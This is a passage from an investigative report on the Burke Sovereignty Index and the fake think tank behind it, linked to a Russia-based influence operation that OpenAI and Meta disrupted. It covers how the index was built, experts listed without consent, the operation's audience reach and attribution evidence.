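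Writers elsewhere used the same index to reach friendlier conclusions. Like Italy, Portugal belongs to the EU, the euro and NATO, yet Foreign Policy Blogs' *Delegated Sovereignty vs Absolute Control* (2026) presents its membership in the EU and the euro as a success. Portugal gave up its monetary policy in exchange for stability and EU funds. Argentina, which kept its own currency, has needed 23 International Monetary Fund programs since 1958. Portugal's economic score is 71.6, compared with 49.8 for Argentina.

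Foreign Policy Blogs' *Greece vs. England* (2026) is more ambivalent. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected their creditors' conditions for further loans, and the government accepted even stricter ones within days. The article treats this as a case of economic dependence overriding a democratic vote. But it also describes how Britain, despite a political sovereignty score of about 77, suffered economically from leaving the EU, and concludes that no country can be completely sovereign.

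An article about Hungary by Foreign Policy Blogs (2026) is closer to the institute's own reports. It connects Hungary's economic score of 64.5 with the billions of euros the EU has withheld over rule-of-law disputes. It also quotes Viktor Orbán telling Hungarians to fear "Brussels, not the East".

Nobody has shown that the operators were involved in these articles. One writer used the scores to defend European integration and another used them to call Italy a hostage, so the scores alone do not lead to a hostile view of the EU. The articles may also have made the index look more balanced than the reports on the institute's site did.

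### How to build a composite index

The Burke Sovereignty Index is a composite index, meaning it combines many indicators into a single score. Many respectable rankings work this way, including those of universities and human development. To make a composite index, researchers must use judgment to choose the indicators, convert them to a common scale, and decide how much each should count before adding them up.

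Choosing an indicator also means deciding whether more of it should raise or lower a country's score. Montenegro, for example, has adopted the EU's rules on data protection and cybersecurity. Foreign Policy Blogs, writing about the Burke index, says that this makes the country's information more secure but limits its ability to make its own decisions. Whether a researcher would add or subtract points for this probably depends on whether they care more about security or independence.

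The index may treat foreign troops similarly. Argentina scores 52.4 for military sovereignty and Portugal 45.4, even though Argentina spends only 0.47% of its GDP on defense. Foreign Policy Blogs attributes the difference mainly to the absence of any significant foreign military presence in Argentina. If the index works this way, it will tend to mark down NATO members that host American troops, although many of them invited the troops for protection from Russia.

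Scaling is necessary because indicators come in different units, such as dollars, soldiers or percentages. A common method gives 0 points to the lowest value and 100 to the highest, and scores the others in proportion. A country's score therefore depends on which value earns 100 points. Argentina's defense spending would get 9.4 points if an index gave 100 points for spending 5% of GDP, and 23.5 if it gave 100 points for 2%. Both choices are defensible, since 2% was NATO's target for years and 5% is its newer one.

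The weights determine how much each area contributes to the total, so they can decide which of two countries ranks higher. In an invented example, Country A scores 80 in the economic, technological and informational areas and 50 in the other four, while Country B scores 50 in those three and 70 in the others. Either country could rank higher, depending on the weights.

| | Country A | Country B |
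|---|---|---|
| Economic, technological and informational scores (each) | 80 | 50 |
| Political, cultural, cognitive and military scores (each) | 50 | 70 |
| Average with equal weights | 62.9 | 61.4 |
| Average with cultural and cognitive counted double | 60.0 | 63.3 |

With equal weights, A leads B by 440 points to 430, out of 700. If cultural and cognitive sovereignty count double, the totals become 540 for A and 570 for B. Divided by nine shares instead of seven, these give averages of 60.0 for A and 63.3 for B. B now ranks above A, although neither country has changed. The example shows that weights can change a ranking, but it is not evidence that the institute adjusted its own.

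Changing the weights does not always change the order. Portugal has 472.4 points in the Burke index and Argentina has 428.7. Argentina is ahead only in culture, by 3.6 points, and in military sovereignty, by 7. Those two areas would have to count more than five times as much as the others for Argentina to overtake Portugal. Weights matter most when countries have similar totals but different strengths, as is probably true of many countries ranked next to each other in a table of nearly 200.

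Equal weights are also a choice, since they make a point for culture worth as much as a point for the economy or the armed forces. Some people would find this sensible and others strange, and there is no neutral way to decide between the two views.

For this reason, readers need to see how a composite index was made. According to Šlerka, the institute's method page lists the indicators and data sources and describes how experts supplement the statistics, but it does not give the experts' individual answers or explain in detail how the institute turns the data into scores.

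An outsider with the same statistics therefore still couldn't calculate Russia's score. The missing information covers the steps that depend most on judgment, where someone could favor a country without falsifying any statistics. Nobody has shown that the institute did this. OpenAI criticized how the institute used the index but did not report checking the calculations.

### The preprint

A more academic account of the index appeared on May 15, 2026, on the preprint server of the American Political Science Association (APSA). A paper's presence on the server does not imply that APSA approves of it.

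*The Sovereignty Gap* uses the same seven areas as the institute's website. It discusses Libya in 2011, Iran, the United States and China, and applies the index to American regional partnerships and to how NATO members should share the cost of defense. It concludes that military and economic dominance can't keep a country independent if its education, supply chains, political cohesion and control over information are getting worse. That warning would apply most obviously to the United States, and it resembles the institute's report about the top-ranked country giving up some of its autonomy.

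The paper makes much weaker claims for the scores than the index's other promoters do. It calls them "heuristic estimates", meaning rough guides, and says they are not "cardinally measured quantities" such as lengths. A 30-meter rope is exactly 10 meters longer than a 20-meter one, but the paper doesn't claim that differences between its scores have a definite meaning in this way. It also describes its pilot results as "illustrative rather than externally replicated", so no independent group had reproduced them.

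These sensible caveats undermine much of what others did with the index. Foreign Policy Blogs gave the gap between Portugal and Argentina as 43.7 points and said it reflected the two countries' strategies. If the scores are only rough guides, the decimal is meaningless and even the size of the gap is doubtful. Adding the scores for the seven areas together is also hard to justify, because nobody knows whether a point of cultural sovereignty is comparable to a point of military sovereignty.

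People who read only the promotional articles would not have known any of this. Before the full index came out, JNS, a news agency that covers Israel and Jewish affairs, published *Behind the rhetoric of sovereignty*, which promised that the index would confront governments with "measurable realities" instead of slogans. Foreign Policy Blogs was quoting scores to one decimal place by March 2026, two months before the preprint went online.

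The preprint was still available on July 11, 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's report. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has publicly tied it to the accounts they removed. According to the abstract, the paper "introduces" the index, which suggests that its authors were close to the institute and hadn't just found the ranking online. But someone could have worked on the index without knowing about the ChatGPT accounts. An author's name alone would not settle the question, since Meta reported that the network had used fictitious authors for other papers.

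### A more open index

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank with offices in several European capitals, has also tried to measure sovereignty. ECFR's *Sovereignty Index* scores the 27 EU members on how much they contribute to Europe's ability to act for itself. It covers climate, defense, the economy, health, migration and technology.

ECFR picked two topics in each area, such as trade and investment for the economy. For each topic it chose indicators of what a country can do and, separately, of what it has committed to doing. The data came from official statistics, opinion polls, other rankings and ECFR's own researchers in the member states. ECFR then converted the indicators to a scale from 0 to 10, often after adjusting for population, and calculated weighted averages. Scores from 6 to 8 count as "good", for example, and scores below 4 as "failing".

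ECFR's scoring also involves judgment. Adjusting for population allows a small country that makes a big effort to outrank a large one that contributes more in total, and a reader who thinks only the total matters could reasonably object. But ECFR explains the adjustment, lists its sources for each area and offers a spreadsheet with the scores for every topic, so the reader can work out how much difference the choices make. ECFR also names its researchers and the foundation that supported the project, Stiftung Mercator, while the institute that published the Burke Sovereignty Index named no founder or leader.

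ECFR openly wants the EU to become more sovereign, and its index favors countries that help. Cooperating through the EU raises a country's score, whereas the institute's reports treated EU membership as a form of captivity. The two organizations use "sovereignty" to mean nearly opposite things, and neither could prove the other wrong with statistics.

ECFR is enthusiastic about the EU, but it still rated European sovereignty "poor" in technology, gave two countries a failing average and put more than twice as many countries in its "underperformers" group as in its "leaders" group. Criticism of Europe's dependence on others is therefore not unusual, and the Burke Institute could have published its own under the names of the people who wrote it.

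Some researchers avoid an overall score. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, collects 155 indicators for 174 countries. Its *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) explains that these produce separate measures for different aspects of democracy and no single index. A reader can see that a country has fair elections and weak courts without anyone having decided how much one makes up for the other. The disadvantage is that this approach doesn't produce an overall ranking, which journalists like. The Burke Institute also published area scores, but its promoters could simply say that Russia was fourth in the world.

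## Experts listed without their consent

The institute's website listed hundreds of experts, who appeared to endorse the articles and the index. At least five have since denied any connection to the institute or turned out never to have heard of it, and two others had died before it existed.

These cases are a small part of the list, and some of the others on it may have agreed to appear. A handful of people in Israel did represent the institute. VSquare's *Journalist Admits to Receiving Cash to Promote Fake Russian Think Tank* (2026) reports that one expert who spread the institute's material in Israeli media admitted taking money, then tried to withdraw the admission. Being listed therefore doesn't show whether a person cooperated.

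### Names and reputations

In some cases, the site is known only to have used a person's name and standing. Brandt does not name the CFR experts who had never heard of the institute or say whether the site also published their work.

Radim Polčák, the Czech vice rector, had his own page on the site. He told investigace.cz that he had "no idea what this is about". According to Šlerka, Polčák learned of his supposed role only when the newsroom contacted him.

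Šlerka also says that some of the experts credited with work on the index don't know about it. That would be worse than listing them without permission, because it would present people as partly responsible for scores they had never seen. But the index panel may not have had the same members as the general list, so Polčák's denial doesn't prove that the institute invented the panel.

### Susan Ariel Aaronson's article

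The site used Aaronson's name with an article she had actually written. Aaronson, who helps lead a US research institute on trustworthy AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she found the situation disturbing. She said that trust matters a great deal in governing AI, and called this a "really weird, you know, situation causing substantial distrust".

A listing that includes a real article is more convincing than a name alone. A cautious reader who looked up the article would have found that Aaronson wrote it, and might then have assumed that her link to the institute was real. The reader could have learned otherwise only by asking her or by noticing that she never mentioned the institute.

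### Experts who had died

Quiroz-Gutierrez also found listings for Jiang Ping and the Israeli political scientist Shlomo Avineri. Both died before the institute was founded, so neither could have agreed to join it.

This is better evidence than a denial, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. A living professor might have forgotten a brief email exchange, or not want to admit to one after OpenAI's report.

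The two names also suggest that whoever compiled the list worked quickly, since checking whether a well-known scholar is still alive takes less than a minute.

### UNICEF and the other partners

UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, denied that it was a partner of the institute. Brandt points out that the institute did not address this denial in its statement about Le Monde's reporting and continued to list UNICEF as a partner on its website. The United Nations and three other supposed partners later told The Insider that they were not partners either.

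The partner list is hard to explain as a clerical mistake. Someone can easily list the wrong professor on a web page, but a partnership normally involves an agreement, a joint project or at least some correspondence, any of which the institute could have produced in its defense. Even if the original entry was an honest error, the institute had no good reason to keep it after UNICEF's denial.

### Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky

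Fukuyama and Chomsky were the most famous academics on the list. Neither replied immediately when Fortune asked for comment in August, and in October Šlerka wrote that neither had officially commented.

Israelinfo's *OpenAI вскрыла фальшивый «израильский институт», созданный в России*, published the day after OpenAI's report, says that UNICEF and the researchers it names had confirmed that they never worked with the institute. It doesn't quote Fukuyama or Chomsky or say whom they told, and the later reports contradict it. Both men probably had no more to do with the institute than Aaronson did, but there is no reliable report that either has denied working with it.

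Israelinfo also mentions Mike Pompeo, the former US secretary of state, among the supposed experts and partners. It reports no response from him.

### Kate Howell's page

The site's page for Kate Howell combined details of two real women. The name and photograph belonged to an Australian professor of food science at the University of Melbourne. OpenAI found the same photo on a 2017 speaker page. But the Burke Institute presented her as an expert at the Migration Policy Institute, where Kate Hooper is a senior policy analyst. The page carried the article on migration governance that Hooper had co-written.

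OpenAI suspected that the wrong credit was deliberate. If it was, changing the surname would have helped hide the source, because Hooper could have searched for her own name without finding the copy.

A careless mistake explains the page better than an attempt to hide where the article came from, since a person hiding the source would probably not have named the organization that published it. Someone could have copied the article, picked Hooper from its three authors, written down the wrong surname and searched the web for a photo of "Kate Howell". That would explain why the page shows the food scientist's face with Hooper's correct affiliation.

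The site also didn't take this precaution with other authors. It posted Aaronson's article under her own name, so she could have found it with a simple search. According to Israelinfo, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that the operation as a whole combined sophisticated planning with careless execution.

OpenAI's interpretation fits Yunas Samad's article on Pakistan better. But OpenAI did not name the professor credited with it, so readers can't check whether a similar name might explain this error too.

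The later change of the credit to Hooper could have been an embarrassed editor's correction or an attempt to get rid of evidence. Hooper did not immediately respond to Fortune, and nobody has reported that she agreed to the new listing.

Under either explanation, the institute probably did not ask Howell or Hooper for permission, because an email to either of them would likely have exposed the mix-up.

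### Harm to the experts

The listings made experts seem to endorse an obscure think tank, and after August 2026 they could make the same experts look like participants in a Russian influence operation. Polčák, for example, helps to run a university in the European Union, but his name appeared on a site that published polemics against the EU. Colleagues, employers or funders who see such a page may not know that he had no part in it.

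VSquare reported an admission that one expert had taken money. This may make people less willing to believe the other experts when they say they knew nothing.

Howell's case is different because the page attributed a second career to her. Someone comparing the page with her university profile might conclude that she was falsely claiming expertise in migration. Hooper and her coauthors also lost credit for their work.

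None of the experts quoted so far has described losing a job, a grant or an invitation. The documented harm is mostly distress and the trouble of having to deny the connection, though people don't always learn why they weren't invited to something.

### Harm to readers

Few readers can judge whether a sovereignty score is sound, so a list of experts may persuade them to trust it even if they never read the experts' articles.

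The mix of names probably also made the institute look politically neutral, since a reader might reasonably think that Fukuyama, Chomsky and Pompeo would not all accept an institute that took sides. Fukuyama is known for defending liberal democracy and Chomsky for decades of criticizing American foreign policy, which Pompeo ran for almost three years.

Readers could also have lost money. Israelinfo, citing Le Monde, says the website asked for donations to an Israeli bank account. Nobody has reported how much it received or whether the list influenced any donor.

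Readers can check a listed affiliation against the expert's university profile or CV, where academics usually mention their outside positions. A missing entry doesn't prove that a listing is false, since many profiles are out of date, but if none of ten listed experts mentions an institute, something is probably wrong.

### How a listed person can find out

Aaronson and Polčák both learned from reporters that they were on the list. Aaronson did not know until Fortune contacted her for its article about OpenAI's findings. OpenAI has not said whether it tried to notify anyone on the list.

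Experts can search for their own name in quotation marks with a word such as "expert" or "fellow", and set up an alert for new results. The institute gave people their own pages, which are easier to find than a name in a long document. The search works less well for people with common names, or for prominent academics whose names already appear on thousands of pages.

Before the correction, Hooper could have found the copy by searching for a distinctive sentence from her article, but not by searching for her name. Howell could have used a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a photograph, although these searches miss many pages.

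### Removal and legal routes

An expert who finds a false listing should save a dated copy before complaining, because the page may change. The original credit on the Howell page disappeared within days, and OpenAI's screenshot is now the easiest way to show its wording.

The next step for a listed expert is to write to the website. Fortune got no immediate answer from the institute's public email address, but the change to Hooper's name shows that someone was still editing the pages and probably following the coverage. If the site ignores the request, the expert can complain to its hosting company or domain registrar, or ask their own university to publish a denial. A denial won't remove the listing, but people who search for the expert may see it.

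European experts can also use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in many cases, erased. An organization normally has a month to respond, after which the person can complain to a national regulator. But the GDPR covers organizations outside the EU only in some cases, such as when they offer services to people there, and the institute could argue that it offered none.

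A search engine may be easier to deal with than an anonymous website. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that search engines must remove a result from searches for a person's name if that person proves the information is manifestly inaccurate. The page stays online, but far fewer people will find it.

Copyright law can help with copied articles and photographs, but it doesn't protect names. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can send a notice to a hosting company, which usually removes the material to avoid being liable for it. But the owner may be a publisher or photographer, so Howell might not be able to send a notice about her own portrait.

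A license to republish an article does not give a website the right to list the author as one of its experts. The open license on Samad's article, for example, does not allow a website that republishes it to imply that Samad endorses the site.

In the United States, state law mainly governs the unauthorized use of a person's name or image. Many states allow people to sue over it, but often only if the use was commercial, which would be debatable for a free website. Aaronson complained to Fortune that there was little federal regulation of such cases and criticized the Trump administration's approach to AI. Stricter AI rules might not have helped her, though, because anyone can add a name to a web page without AI, and nobody has shown that AI was involved in her listing.

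Israeli law may be more relevant, because the institute registered there as a nonprofit. This gives a claimant an organization to sue, but they would still have to show that it was responsible for the website. Under Israel's Privacy Protection Law, using someone's name or picture for profit without their consent violates their privacy. A court would have to decide whether a think tank that asks for donations is using the names for profit.

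The families of Avineri and Jiang have fewer options because the GDPR does not apply to the dead. Countries also have different rules on who can defend a dead person's reputation.

No listed expert is publicly known to have sued. A lawsuit abroad could easily be a bigger burden on the expert than the listing has been, and most people would probably settle for a public denial.

### The list after OpenAI's report

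The institute kept its list online after the denials. Polčák was still on it when Šlerka published the Czech version of the investigation on October 7, six weeks after OpenAI's report.

The parody later that month renamed the organization the "Ilya Boxer Institute". The Insider does not say what happened to the individual expert pages. Even if they are gone, copies may remain in search results and web archives, and an expert who wants those removed has to ask each service separately. Archived copies are some of the best evidence that the listing was false, so an expert may prefer to leave them up.

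## How far the material spread

The available figures suggest that few people saw the institute's posts. OpenAI and Meta each described part of the institute's social media audience, but neither published visitor numbers for its website.

### Posts and official accounts

OpenAI wrote that typical posts got few views and that the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, but it gave no figures for either. An occasional post may have done much better, although OpenAI would probably have mentioned one that was widely viewed.

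The Jerusalem Post repeated that engagement was generally low, but added that the posts led "anyone who came across them to believe" that they represented verified academic research. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI did not survey readers, and some of the few people who saw a post may have ignored it or thought it was nonsense.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT increased the audience. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that its services had not significantly increased the audiences of the operations it had disrupted. It made no such statement about the institute, but the low view counts suggest that ChatGPT did not significantly increase the institute's audience either, at least outside Telegram.

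### Facebook, Instagram and the ads

Meta gave more precise figures. About 200 accounts followed one or more of the nine Pages it removed, and about 200 followed one or more of the eight Instagram accounts. Some people may have followed both, so the combined following was between about 200 and 400 people.

The invented analysts with AI-generated faces had almost no followers, even though Meta used them to illustrate a new trend. More people may have seen their videos, since Instagram also recommends Reels to users who don't follow the account, but Meta did not publish view counts.

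The operators also spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram ads. If they wanted followers, they paid at least $16 for each one, which would be a very poor result. They may instead have wanted people to see a message or visit the website. In that case, the ads could have reached far more people than the accounts did. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand views, the budget would buy 640,000 views, most of them probably lasting a second or two.

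Meta did not say what the ads promoted or how many people saw them. Its automated systems block many ads from such networks before they run. But platforms normally charge only for ads they have shown, so some of these ads probably ran.

The network targeted Western audiences, particularly in France, and its operators paid for ads mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta did not explain why they used quetzales, but they may have used an advertising account or payment card that they got from someone in Guatemala. In a separate case involving France and Spain, Meta found fake profiles placing ads. The operators had apparently bought some of these profiles from account farms.

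Meta also found the institute's network on TikTok and YouTube, which OpenAI had not mentioned. No audience figures are available for either. That gap is significant because both services show videos to people who have never heard of the account, so one popular video could easily have had more viewers than all the Facebook Pages together.

### The Telegram channels

The operation had larger audiences on Telegram, where its channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, according to OpenAI. An operator had ChatGPT make logos for twelve of these channels. If all twelve were in that range, they had 120,000 to 240,000 followers in total. The number of people would be smaller, because someone who followed three channels would be counted three times.

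Most of the 100,000 or more people who followed these Telegram channels were probably not following the institute, so they should not all be counted as its audience. The channels covered politics in five countries, and only some channels ever mentioned the institute. Someone who joined Lahme Ente to read complaints about the German government may never have noticed the institute's name.

Views on the posts that mentioned the institute would be a better measure. Telegram shows a view count under each post in a public channel, so an outsider could have added up the counts while the channels were online. OpenAI did not publish that total.

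The Telegram channels, with their blunt posts, had by far the largest known following of any part of the operation, and they didn't need an index or a list of professors to attract it. That makes them important for judging the operation as a whole, especially if its main purpose was to spread criticism of Ukraine and the EU.

### Why follower counts are weak evidence

A follower count includes people who have stopped using the service or who scroll past the posts, as well as accounts that do not belong to real people. Meta's report describes an operation in Pakistan that mass-produced about 575,000 accounts, probably to store them for later use.

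Channel owners can also buy Telegram subscribers. There is no evidence that the operators did so, but the published figures can't rule it out. Comparing followers with views would help, because a channel with 15,000 followers but only 200 views per post probably has very few readers.

Follower counts can also understate an audience, because people can read a public channel without joining it and forward its posts to friends who don't follow it. Counts from after August 25, 2026 may include journalists and researchers who started following the accounts to study them.

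### The Breakout Scale

Because audience numbers are unreliable, OpenAI also rated the operation by where its material had spread. It used the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, introduced in a 2020 paper for Brookings, an American think tank.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
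| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, with mainstream media amplifying it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

The scale's advantage is that outsiders can often check where a message appeared, even though they can rarely find out what readers thought of it. It does not measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind.

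OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. It described this category as covering multiple platforms "with some indications of breakout to authentic audiences", but did not say what the indications were in this case.

The first half of the description clearly fits. OpenAI found posts on five platforms, and Meta's findings add Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The second half is harder to confirm. Opening channels for readers in five countries puts material in front of five communities, but that doesn't mean any real user passed it on. The Telegram followers are probably the best sign of an authentic audience. Without them, the institute's own accounts would look more like Category Two, with posts on many platforms and hardly any readers.

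OpenAI based its rating on social media and did not mention any newspaper or journal that had used the institute's work. There is some evidence that the material also spread outside social media, which could justify a higher category.

### Opinion articles about the index

Rachel Avraham, a journalist in Israel, wrote the JNS opinion article about the index. In it she describes herself as "an expert of the International Burke Institute". The article has no visible date, but she writes that the full index will come out "this December". Other articles were already discussing the index in January 2026, so she must have meant December 2025.

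The Jewish Exponent, a Philadelphia newspaper, reprinted the JNS article and labeled it as opinion. The reprint, which introduced the paper's readers to the institute, was online by March 2026, at least five months before OpenAI exposed the operation.

Avraham also wrote at least three of the Foreign Policy Blogs articles that cite the index. One, about Albania and Montenegro, appeared on January 26, 2026, and ends by directing readers to the institute for its method and rankings. Another, comparing Greece and Britain, followed on March 20. These articles present the institute as an outside authority, and the biography below them does not mention her connection to it.

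Her third article, Foreign Policy Blogs' *Measuring Sovereignty in an Age of Strategic Illusions* (2026), came out a day later and was aimed at American defense policy. She reports that the United States scored 650.9 points out of 700 and China 649.1, and argues that this 1.8-point gap should "fundamentally reshape the debate in Washington". The gap is about 0.3% of the scale, which means little because the preprint about the index calls the scores rough estimates.

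It is debatable whether articles like these count as media pickup. An editor at JNS presumably read the article and decided to publish it, and JNS has real readers, so the message did get beyond social media. But Avraham was writing as one of the institute's experts, much as a company's spokesperson might write a letter to a newspaper, and such a letter is not news coverage. Readers of the JNS article, at least, could see Avraham's affiliation.

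The Breakout Scale is more useful if "amplify" means that someone outside the operation repeated the material. Otherwise, an operation could reach Category Four just by submitting enough opinion articles until an editor accepted one. On this reading, the JNS article and its reprint show that the institute's supporters could get its name into print, which falls short of Category Four. The three articles on Foreign Policy Blogs add little, since they come from the same writer. (None of this shows that Avraham knew about the operators in Russia.)

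### Papers on research platforms

Meta did not name the academic platforms where the operators had tried to place papers by fictitious authors. It also did not say how many papers there were, how long they stayed online or whether anyone read them.

If the academic websites hosting the papers were preprint servers, like the one that hosts *The Sovereignty Gap*, the papers had been checked much less than a journal article would be. But a link to a well-known academic website may look just as impressive to someone who doesn't know the difference.

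The operators upload a paper themselves, just as they open a Telegram channel, so an upload doesn't count as pickup the way press coverage does. A citation by another researcher would count.

### Citations by other media and scholars

In October, about six weeks after OpenAI's assessment, Šlerka reported that the index and several of the institute's studies had reached "reputable media outlets and academic texts". This is the best reason to think that OpenAI's rating was too low.

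Whether the operation meets the test for Category Four depends on how the outlets used the material. A news article that quoted Russia's fourth place as fact, written by a journalist with no connection to the institute, would clearly count as amplification. A contributor's column would face the same objection as the JNS column. The many articles exposing the institute since August don't count either, since they warn readers about the material instead of passing it on.

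Much of the research on the institute's website was genuine. A scholar who cited Yunas Samad's article from the site under the wrong name would be repeating sound research with a false credit. That would make the institute look more respectable but would not spread a pro-Russian message. A citation of the index would help the operators more.

The scale also has no category for academic texts. A journal footnote might have only a few dozen readers, but it can stay in circulation for decades, and later authors may copy it without checking the source. Search engines and chatbots may also treat it as a sign that the index is reliable. Neither OpenAI nor Meta reported whether any chatbot had repeated the institute's scores.

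OpenAI's rating is reasonable for what happened on social media. If even one of the mainstream outlets in Šlerka's investigation repeated the index uncritically, the operation as a whole would technically belong in Category Four. That category would reflect the kind of place the material reached more than how many people read it, so Brandt could still be right that the operation's reach was modest.

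The evidence for the two highest categories is much weaker. The Insider reported that the institute's leaders had ties to political activists, rabbis and members of Israel's parliament, and that public figures had taken part in events with the organizations involved. Category Five would require public figures to recommend the index to their followers, not just attend events. For Category Six, Avraham wrote in JNS that she works with governments on strengthening sovereignty, but she did not name any, and no government is known to have based a decision on the index.

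### Websites resembling Forbes and Rolling Stone

The institute's content also appeared on websites with names similar to those of magazines such as Forbes and Rolling Stone. Šlerka's Czech original mentions only the similar names, while the English version adds that the sites imitated the magazines. A similar name alone is weaker evidence of deception than a copied logo and layout.

Such names can be effective because both magazines license their brands to publishers abroad, so a reader who finds an unfamiliar site with "Forbes" in its name may take it for a local edition. The institute's promoters could then share the link on social media as if a famous magazine had covered the institute's work.

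It is not clear who ran these sites. The operators could have built them or bought space on someone else's. Some websites with impressive names publish almost anything for a fee. Meta describes a different Russian network that placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of President Putin, on pay-to-play news sites. The network placed one article on a site called "Wall Street Publication" and then ran ads promoting that article.

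Meta does not mention lookalike magazines in its account of the institute, and no visitor numbers for them are available. Regardless of their traffic, the magazines do not count toward Category Four, because a site that only resembles Forbes is not mainstream media, and if someone paid for the articles, no independent editor chose them.

### Corrections and broken links

No outlet is known to have retracted an article that cited the index. On November 17, 2026, nearly three months after OpenAI's report, the JNS article was still online without a correction or an editor's note. International Business Times published its contributor's favorable article after the report came out.

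JNS may not see anything to correct, because the article gives its author's name and her role at the institute and contains few factual claims. A short note about what OpenAI and Meta found would still help readers, who otherwise have no reason to doubt that the institute is an ordinary think tank.

These articles lost their source when the parody later replaced the institute's website. The January article on Foreign Policy Blogs suggests looking for the rankings there, but readers who did so found "The Boxer Sovereignty Index, 2026 Edition" instead.

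## Who was behind it

OpenAI and Meta both found that accounts promoting the institute originated in Russia, but neither named the employer of the people behind them. Where the ChatGPT users were, who controlled the institute and who paid for it are separate questions. For instance, a marketing firm in Moscow could promote an institute that Israelis run, whether or not the institute's money comes from Moscow.

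### Where the ChatGPT users were

OpenAI wrote that the banned accounts "very likely originated in Russia". Later in the same report, it referred to "ChatGPT users in Russia" without the qualification. The more careful wording is better to quote because OpenAI gave no reason for the added certainty.

The only reasons OpenAI published for linking the accounts to Russia are that the users wrote prompts in Russian and used VPNs. Russian prompts alone would be weak evidence, since millions of people outside Russia write in Russian. Several hundred thousand Russian speakers live in Israel, according to *The Shin Bet Must Confront Russian Political Interference in Israel*, a paper from the Israeli think tank Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security. But people in Israel don't need a VPN to use ChatGPT, as people in Russia do, so the combination of Russian prompts and VPNs fits Russia better.

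OpenAI probably had more evidence than this. A user who forgets to switch on their VPN even once can reveal their real internet address. Phone numbers, payment details and a device's time zone may also reveal a location. OpenAI did not say whether it used any of these. It had good reason not to, because the operators would have learned what to fix, but outsiders have to take its judgment largely on trust.

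Meta found "links to actors in Russia" in its own account data, which is a useful second assessment even though OpenAI had tipped it off. The technical indicators that Meta published probably won't be enough for outsiders to confirm who was responsible, because such lists typically contain web addresses and account names, which help researchers find related sites but rarely identify the operators.

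Meta gave only the country behind the Burke network, but it was more specific about other networks in the same report. It attributed one to Russian individuals, some of whom it had earlier suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" that closed in 2023. It linked another to foreign freelancers who were probably working for Russians.

Two companies with different data reached the same conclusion, so the attribution to Russia is very probably right. Neither company said that the Russian government employed the operators.

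### The language clues

The best-known clue is the phrase "the Svetofor coalition" in an article on the institute's website about Germany's traffic-light coalition. "Svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light", and Russian writers often capitalize the coalition's nickname and put it in quotation marks, as they would a brand name. Translation software probably mistook the word for a proper name and spelled it in Latin letters instead of translating it.

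Several Slavic languages have a version of the word, but the spelling *svetofor* narrows them down a little and fits Russian best. In Latin letters, the Ukrainian word would normally be spelled *svitlofor* and the Bulgarian one *svetofar*, while Polish and Czech use quite different words.

The extract about Germany that OpenAI published contains another possible clue. The country is "it" in one sentence and "she" in the next ("And she needs politicians"). Germany is feminine in Russian, and translation software sometimes carries the gender over. This is weaker evidence, because Germany is also feminine in French and some English writers still call countries "she".

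In its profile, the Telegram channel "American Observer" offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". An American editor would be unlikely to write this, which casts doubt on the channel's claim to be an American outlet. But the phrase doesn't show what the writer's first language was, and nobody has explained what "hazzy" means. The stronger evidence of a Russian connection is that a ChatGPT user repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channel.

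These clues are only about language, so they can't show which country the writer was in or who the writer worked for. A Russian speaker in Haifa, Berlin or Almaty could have written the article about Germany, and so could a freelancer who didn't know who the client was. Someone could also have copied it from a Russian website and run it through a translator, just as the institute copied much else from other people. In that case the original author might have had nothing to do with the operation.

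Nobody has traced any of these slips to ChatGPT, so they don't contradict Brandt's point about AI removing language mistakes from the promotional posts. But the campaign as a whole still contained such mistakes, and readers could have found them without an AI company's help.

She also wrote that AI helps influence operators "complicate attribution". This is true for readers who see only a fluent English post, but less so for OpenAI, which could read the request that produced it.

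### Who controlled the institute

Meta and OpenAI differ most on who was behind the institute. Meta called the "creation and backstopping of a fabricated think tank" the operation's central tactic, which means the operators, or people working with them, set the institute up. OpenAI wrote that it could not determine the relationship between the operators, the institute and the people in Israel. Meta may have known more by the time it published, but it did not say what its conclusion was based on.

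About two days after the story broke, Ynetnews wrote that the evidence showed a Russia-based campaign using and promoting an institute, but did not conclusively prove that Moscow had created and controlled the whole organization. This cautious reading was fair at the time. Reporters have since learned more about the institute itself.

The Insider found that the institute was a registered Israeli nonprofit. An Israeli nonprofit association needs at least two founders, and the public can look up its filings. Somebody is therefore legally responsible for the organization, even though its website named no founder or leader. But the people who sign the forms don't always make the decisions, so Israeli names on the registration wouldn't show whether the idea for the institute came from Israel or Russia.

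According to Ynetnews, the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that online evidence connects the institute with Dor Moriah, an Israeli charity with alleged links to Russia's Foreign Ministry. The Israelis who run the charity have roots in Russia and Ukraine. Neither organization answered the magazine's questions. Ynetnews does not say what kind of connection Der Spiegel found, and it could be anything from a shared director to a shared event. Even if the charity does have ties to the ministry, that would not necessarily mean the institute does too.

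*Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman*, an investigation for The Insider (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026), goes further and treats fake "expert centers" as something the Kremlin created for its disinformation work in Israel. The parody that replaced the institute's website soon afterwards mocked Ilya Gambashidze, the head of the Social Design Agency (SDA). This shows whom the parodist blamed, but it isn't additional evidence, because the parodist may have read the article.

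### The people in Israel

OpenAI did not name the handful of people in Israel who may have represented the institute. Šlerka also mentions public traces linking the institute to real people there.

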